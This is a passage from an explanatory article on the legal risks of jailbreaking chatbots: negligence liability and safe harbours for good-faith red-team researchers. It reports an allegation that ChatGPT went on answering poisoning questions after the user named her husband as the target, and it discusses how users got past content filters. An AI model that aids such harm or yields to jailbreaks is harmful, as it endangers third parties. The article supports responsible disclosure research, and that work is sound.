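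Gates says his wife asked ChatGPT about poisoning in at least 25 conversations. Allegedly, she first presented her questions as self-protection, and ChatGPT kept answering even after she made clear that he was the target. He became seriously ill for three days. He also says that ChatGPT encouraged unfounded fears about him and that OpenAI put user engagement ahead of safety. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* also reports the allegation about engagement.

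OpenAI replied that safety is its top priority and that it had banned the user and given information to the police, with whom it is cooperating, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. The reported statement doesn't give the date of the ban. If OpenAI banned the user before Gates called the police, its monitoring worked to some extent, but a ban after the police became involved would be weak evidence about its safeguards.

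#### Duty

To win a negligence claim, Gates first has to show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care. People generally have no legal duty to stop one stranger from hurting another. California courts make exceptions, mainly for defendants who helped create the danger or have a special relationship with one of the people involved. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take reasonable steps to protect that person.

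Gates wants the court to make OpenAI detect and interrupt conversations in which a user seems to be planning violence against an identifiable person. This duty would closely resemble the one in *Tarasoff*. OpenAI could answer that a chatbot company doesn't know its users the way a therapist knows a patient. Gates may do better to argue that OpenAI helped create the danger, because its product allegedly generated the plan.

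It may not matter that Gates wasn't the one using ChatGPT. In an earlier suit over a murder in Connecticut, the victim's side also argues that OpenAI is responsible for harm to someone who never used the product. Collins, O’Brien and Ortutay (2025) quote the complaint as saying that the victim could not protect herself "from a danger she could not see".

#### Foreseeability

Gates has to show that a careful company would expect some users to seek help with hurting people, but not that OpenAI could have predicted what would happen in his marriage. OpenAI plainly expects such requests, since it trains ChatGPT to refuse them and has staff who decide when to call the police. It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have recognised the danger in these conversations. Twenty-five conversations about poison, some with a named target, would be much easier to spot than a single disguised question.

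A jailbreak could help the provider here, because the provider could argue that the user had invented a trick no reasonable engineer would have expected. That argument would be much weaker if a finder had reported the same trick a month earlier. In the North Carolina case, the only disguise described in the published allegations is the wife's claim that she was protecting herself.

#### Causation

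Gates also has to show that ChatGPT's answers contributed substantially to the harm. OpenAI could argue that his wife would have found the same information elsewhere, and that she chose to commit the crime. The second argument isn't always enough, because a court can hold a company responsible if the crime was the danger it should have guarded against.

The first argument resembles the test for a jailbreak's capability gain. Gates says ChatGPT tailored its answers to him and strengthened his wife's motive. The chat records can show how specific the answers were, but they are weaker evidence of what she would have done without those answers, especially if the couple were already discussing divorce, as Gates says.

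No court seems to have settled these questions for chatbots. In February 2026, a case brought with the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyer represents Gates, joined similar suits against OpenAI in a single San Francisco proceeding. A ruling there on duty or causation could influence Gates's case.

### Whether fear of lawsuits discourages records

Barton-Cooper and Gleave plausibly suggest that fear of negligence suits may keep providers from acknowledging jailbreak reports. Suppose Quill's provider logs the reader's paragraph and does nothing for three months, and then someone uses it to cause harm. A claimant's lawyer could use the log to show that the provider knew. Companies had another reason to worry after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, when OpenAI's internal debate about a referral became public.

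But ignoring a report does little to protect a provider. The finder still has a copy, and a court can make the provider search its mailboxes. Jurors may also think worse of a company that never read a warning than of one that read it and took three weeks to build a fix. US courts generally don't let claimants use a later repair to prove earlier negligence, so a provider has little reason to fear that fixing a jailbreak will be treated as an admission of fault. But that rule doesn't keep the original report out of court.

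The companies' behaviour also doesn't fit the theory well. OpenAI faces several lawsuits over ChatGPT, yet it is one of only two leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Fear of liability may affect the terms of these routes more than whether they exist. For instance, an NDA can stop someone who finds a jailbreak from talking to the press, although it usually can't stop a court from demanding evidence.

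#### Illinois bill SB 3444

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies worry about liability, citing SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI models. OpenAI testified for it in April 2026. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI backed away from the bill after a public backlash.

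Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say in their August article whether the bill passed. The Illinois legislature's records should show the outcome.

OpenAI's testimony shows that it wanted less liability, but it doesn't show that OpenAI or anyone else ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. A law like SB 3444 might make providers less afraid of keeping records, but it would also weaken their reason to act on them. Such a law probably wouldn't affect a case like Gates's, which involves one victim. A better rule would give providers a reason to keep records by treating a quick, documented response to a report as evidence of reasonable care in the provider's defence.

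### Whether pursuing users hides weak safeguards

When a provider sues a user or a prosecutor charges one, attention shifts from the safeguard that failed to the person who got past it. In its complaint, for example, Microsoft says that customers must keep their API keys secret and advises them to use a stronger login method for live systems. It also says that keys are the default login method for most of its cloud services. A customer might ask why the weaker method is the default, but the defendants have little reason to raise the point and may never appear in court.

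Microsoft says it blocked the methods the group had used to get past its filters, improved its safeguards and helped the affected customers improve their security, none of which prevented it from suing.

In North Carolina, the criminal investigation drew attention to the safeguards. After the police obtained his wife's chat records, Gates learned what ChatGPT had allegedly told her, and he has used those chats in his case against OpenAI. A conviction would not automatically clear OpenAI, because a civil court can hold more than one party responsible for the same injury. But OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that she is to blame, and jurors may be more willing to blame her than a company whose software she used.

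When a provider announces a lawsuit or a referral, it could explain in general terms how the user got past its safeguards, whether anyone had reported the method before, and what it has changed since. This would make it harder to accuse the provider of shifting the blame.

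## Protecting good-faith researchers from legal action

A provider could also take legal action against a researcher who jailbreaks its chatbot to get the flaw fixed. The researcher may type exactly what an offender would, and the provider's logs record the prompts but not the reason for them.

Testing usually also breaks the provider's rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to bypass its safeguards, including by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The policy exempts some security research from other rules, including those on breaking into computer systems, but not from this one. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the user, limit their access or close their account, although running into a block doesn't by itself count as a breach.

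*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

### What a provider can waive

A researcher faces several separate risks, and the provider controls only some of them.

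| Risk | Who can act | Can the provider remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The provider | Yes |
| Claim for breach of contract | The provider | Yes |
| Computer misuse charge | Prosecutors | Not directly, but permission given before the test undermines the charge |
| Claim for circumventing a technical lock | Mainly the owner of the software | Yes, for its own software |
| Possession of illegal output | Police and prosecutors | No |

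A company's promise not to sue protects researchers less than its permission to test, because computer misuse laws in the United States and Britain depend on whether the user had authorisation. A company that writes "we will not sue you" gives up only its own legal claims. If it writes "you are authorised to run this test", a prosecutor would have to argue that the researcher lacked permission the company had plainly given.

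No company can authorise someone to possess material that the law forbids. Anthropic says it will report to the authorities any sexual images of children that it detects, and its policy makes no exception for researchers. A provider's permission doesn't extend to other companies' systems, so someone testing a shop's chatbot needs the shop's permission too.

### How the providers word their promises

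Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its disclosure policy. Jailbreak testing probably falls outside that promise, because the February 2025 policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with what the models write. In the same policy, Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks. A researcher could fairly argue that the company shouldn't sue someone for accepting the invitation, but the invitation covers the report and doesn't mention the testing that came before it. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules repeat the promise and again put jailbreaks out of scope.

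Even a researcher who stays within the policy depends on Anthropic's goodwill, because the promise applies only if the researcher acted in good faith "in our sole determination". Researchers must also obey every applicable law, so Anthropic could treat an alleged hacking offence as a breach of the policy, even though that is the kind of allegation they most need protection from. The promise excludes anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions. It also covers only legal action, so Anthropic could still close the researcher's account.

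Researchers accepted into Anthropic's biological bug bounty are better protected from legal action. The company gives them access to a model for "authorized red-teaming activities", which appears to be the prior authorisation that its usage policy requires. In return, they must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI's wording was broader, at least in July 2024. Under its bounty rules at the time, OpenAI did not pay for jailbreaks, but it still protected people who looked for them by promising a safe harbour for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". It also said researchers were "authorized to perform testing" within the rules. SecurityWeek reported that the Safety Bug Bounty OpenAI opened in March 2026 follows the rules of its security bounty, with several additions. Researchers should check that the current rules still include the sentence about model issues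 before relying on it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe harbours may not clearly apply when a company excludes jailbreaks from its security programmes, as Google does. Anyone testing Gemini should assume they have no protection unless Google has agreed to the test in writing.

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code, has unusually generous bounty terms. It promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over accidental or good-faith breaches of its rules. Before it shares the substance of a report with another affected company, it gets that company to commit not to take legal action against the researcher. These terms apply only to GitHub's own bounty, so someone testing a Microsoft chatbot should check the terms for that product, including whether they mention jailbreaks or only security flaws.

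None of these promises binds a prosecutor. GitHub can decline to call the police, but officers who hear of the research from someone else can still investigate.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

On 20 January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) announced a standard promise that companies can adopt for AI testing. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the promise covers testing specific to AI systems, such as attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and tests for unintended outputs.

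The standard avoids some of the weaknesses in Anthropic's wording. A company can't decide on its own that a researcher acted in bad faith. If the two disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. The company also can't withdraw the protection because of a later dispute. Companies that adopt the standard commit to supporting researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. "Support" might mean a letter confirming that the company had authorised the test or paying for a lawyer, so a researcher should ask which the company is offering.

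Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour for security research is on by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI version doesn't change which systems a programme covers, so a company could display the badge while excluding its chatbot from the programme. In HackerOne's record of the May 2026 rules for Anthropic's ordinary bounty, the fields for both safe harbours are empty. This suggests Anthropic had adopted neither for that programme, but an empty field is weak evidence, and the badge on a programme's public page is a more reliable guide.

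### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, the main federal hacking law. Its definition has three parts:

- the researcher accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw;
- the researcher works in a way designed to avoid harm;
- the researcher uses the results primarily to make that kind of device or service, or the people who use it, safer.

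Prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. If that section advises against the charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead, and sometimes get approval. Under the policy, violating a website's terms of service isn't enough on its own for a federal charge. This helps anyone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account, whether or not they are doing research.

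The definition of research fits jailbreaks less well. A hole in a safety classifier is arguably a security flaw, but a tendency to give biased or toxic answers probably isn't. The definition also refers to protecting a service and its users, while a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions mostly endangers people who have never used the chatbot. A reasonable prosecutor would probably overlook that distinction, but a researcher can't be sure of it.

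The department has known about this gap since at least April 2024, when HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked it to protect independent AI testing explicitly. Eighteen months later, HackerOne's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) told the White House's science office that people who test AI for harms other than security flaws still faced legal risk. HackerOne sells AI testing services, so it benefits from clearer rules, but its reading of the policy is sound.

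The policy has other limits. It covers only federal prosecutors, who could still bring charges under other laws. The department can also replace it, as it replaced its 2014 version. State prosecutors can use their own hacking laws. Private companies can still sue, as the law firm WSGR pointed out when the policy appeared.

### The copyright exemption that the US refused

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from the ban on circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers requested an exemption for testing generative AI. The Justice Department supported protection for people who test models for bias, but the Office rejected the request.

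The U.S. Copyright Office refused the exemption, but its reasons were more favorable to researchers than the refusal suggests. According to its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), an exemption would not have solved the problems researchers described, such as bans and limits on how many requests they could send. These problems arise because providers control their own services, so they would continue regardless of what copyright law allowed.

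The Office also concluded that the researchers didn't seem to be circumventing anything in the legal sense. They logged in with valid accounts, and most federal trial courts have held that using valid login details isn't circumvention, even without permission, though breaking into the login system would be different. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Office took the same view of jailbreak prompts and of opening a new account after a ban.

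This reasoning weakens Microsoft's claim in the Storm-2139 case that getting past content filters is circumvention. But the Office called the evidence about which works the researchers were accessing "thin", and a judge could disagree with its conclusion. The decision also doesn't affect hacking law or contracts. For example, opening a second account after a ban may be fine under copyright law, but it breaches Anthropic's usage policy.

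IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who said the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy". Researchers could petition again until 24 August 2026, for exemptions that would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office published its proposed rule on 28 October 2026, and the existing exemption for good-faith security research is listed for renewal. If the Office is right that people who test hosted chatbots don't need an exemption, renewal would make little difference to them.

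### Changes in Britain and the EU

In December 2025 the UK's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding a defence to the Computer Misuse Act for researchers who find and share flaws, provided they meet certain safeguards. Researchers in Britain would need to check whether Parliament has passed such a defence, and whether it covers anything beyond ordinary security flaws.

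Hacking law in the EU varies by country. Portugal changed its cybercrime law the same month to protect people who look for security flaws in the public interest, if they meet strict conditions such as prompt reporting. Neither change was designed for jailbreaks, so a court might still have to decide whether a chatbot has a security flaw if it answers a question it was meant to refuse.

### The Longpre proposals

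In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue over good-faith research that followed published rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't ban researchers' accounts for such research. A university or another independent body could vet researchers in advance, and anyone the company banned could appeal.

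The second commitment is more unusual, because most safe harbours deal only with lawsuits. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre explained that researchers fear losing their accounts and perhaps their chances of a job at the companies they test. A company can close an account in minutes without going to court, so most researchers are much more likely to be banned than sued.

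Longpre and a larger group developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which proposed standard flaw reports with rules of engagement for researchers, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of AI flaw and include a legal safe harbour, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. The work led to the reporting website FLARE-AI and included trials with hundreds of testers at the hacking conference DEF CON, according to Zhu and colleagues. Agreed rules of engagement would make a safe harbour more reliable because an outsider could check whether a researcher had followed them, whereas Anthropic's wording leaves the judgement to Anthropic alone.

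### Could criminals pose as researchers?

One objection to protecting good-faith researchers is that anyone can claim to be one. GAO's investigators got attack plans from four chatbots partly by lying about themselves, and a criminal could do the same.

Anthropic's ordinary bounty already requires participants to register with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to each request, so staff can match unusual traffic to a known tester. A jailbreak programme could require the same. The identity checks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for their clearinghouse would go further, and make most sense for weapons research.

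Limits on how much output researchers may collect also help distinguish good-faith research from misuse. A researcher needs only one or two answers to prove that a jailbreak works, so collecting 200 pages of attack code suggests another purpose.

A reporting deadline is probably the most useful test of good faith. An offender who reports a jailbreak gives it up, because the provider's engineers can then block the prompt. But an offender could still use the jailbreak for a month and then report it to look respectable, so the deadline should run from the first successful test, which the provider can find in its logs.

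Legal protection for researchers should end when they misuse a jailbreak. Someone who tests a jailbreak and later uses the answer to trick a pensioner out of money has committed fraud, and no safe harbour would cover it.

With these conditions, a legal safe harbour helps an offender very little, because it doesn't make the model easier to jailbreak and doesn't stop the police from investigating. Protection from bans is riskier, because an attacker whose account the provider can't close can keep trying indefinitely. A provider could limit that protection to registered accounts and keep the right to pause an account for a few days while its staff check what the user is doing.

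### Three finders

Suppose three people each find a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write working attack code. Each uses their own account and stops after one answer.

- Elif reports it to the provider within a day.
- Farid reports it, hears nothing for 90 days, and posts the full method online.
- Greta tells the provider that she has a jailbreak and wants £5,000 before she gives any details.

The table applies three sets of rules. It assumes that Anthropic's disclosure rules cover jailbreaks, which they probably don't.

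| | Elif | Farid | Greta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure rules | Meets them | Breaks them, because he published without Anthropic's written notice | Breaks them, because she made payment a condition |
| OpenAI's rules of July 2024 | Meets them | Breaks them, because he published without OpenAI's authorisation | Breaks them, because a report must be unconditional |
| Justice Department policy | Probably good faith | Uncertain | Probably not good faith |

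Elif has done everything right, but she could still lose her account if the provider didn't authorise the test. She should give the account name in her report and ask the provider to confirm in writing that it won't act against her.

Farid's case is harder. OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of a report, but that aim didn't permit him to publish without authorisation, and Anthropic sets itself no deadline. Read literally, both sets of rules let a company stop him publishing indefinitely by not replying. That is a fault in the rules, but it doesn't make posting the full method a good idea. The Justice Department's policy is about why and how he accessed the computer, so publication alone might not remove its protection. But a prosecutor could cite the post as evidence that he wasn't mainly trying to make anyone safer. His position would have been much stronger if he had published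 the dates, the severity and the provider's name but withheld the prompt.

Greta may not have committed a crime. Asking whether a company pays for reports is fine, and so is selling a finding to a legitimate broker. But she loses both companies' protection by refusing to give details until the provider pays. If she also says she will post the jailbreak online unless she is paid, her message could amount to extortion, which the Justice Department gives as its example of bad faith.

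### A checklist before testing

1. **Consider an open-weight model.** If a copy on your own computer will answer the research question, no provider can ban you for the test. Laws on illegal output still apply.
2. **Look for a programme that authorises the test.** Read its NDA before applying, since it may stop you from warning other providers.
3. **Read the usage policy and the safe harbour together.** Check whether the safe harbour mentions jailbreaks or model testing, who decides what counts as good faith, and whether it covers account bans. Save dated copies, because the provider can change either document.
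4. **If the wording is unclear, ask in writing and wait for an answer.** Silence isn't permission. Anthropic gives a contact address for such questions in its disclosure policy.
5. **Get permission from anyone else whose system you will touch,** such as a shop that runs the chatbot.
6. **Check the law where you live** on malware, weapons instructions and terrorist material. Never try to produce sexual images of children.
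7. **Write down your purpose, your test requests and the point at which you will stop.** A dated plan is better evidence of good faith than an explanation after a ban.
8. **Use only your own account, and identify yourself as the programme requires.** If the provider bans you, appeal instead of opening another account.
9. **Decide where you will send the report, and send it within a day of the first success.** Don't attach a price or a threat.
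10. **Talk to a lawyer first** if the test involves weapons or live computer systems, or if the provider has already told you to stop.
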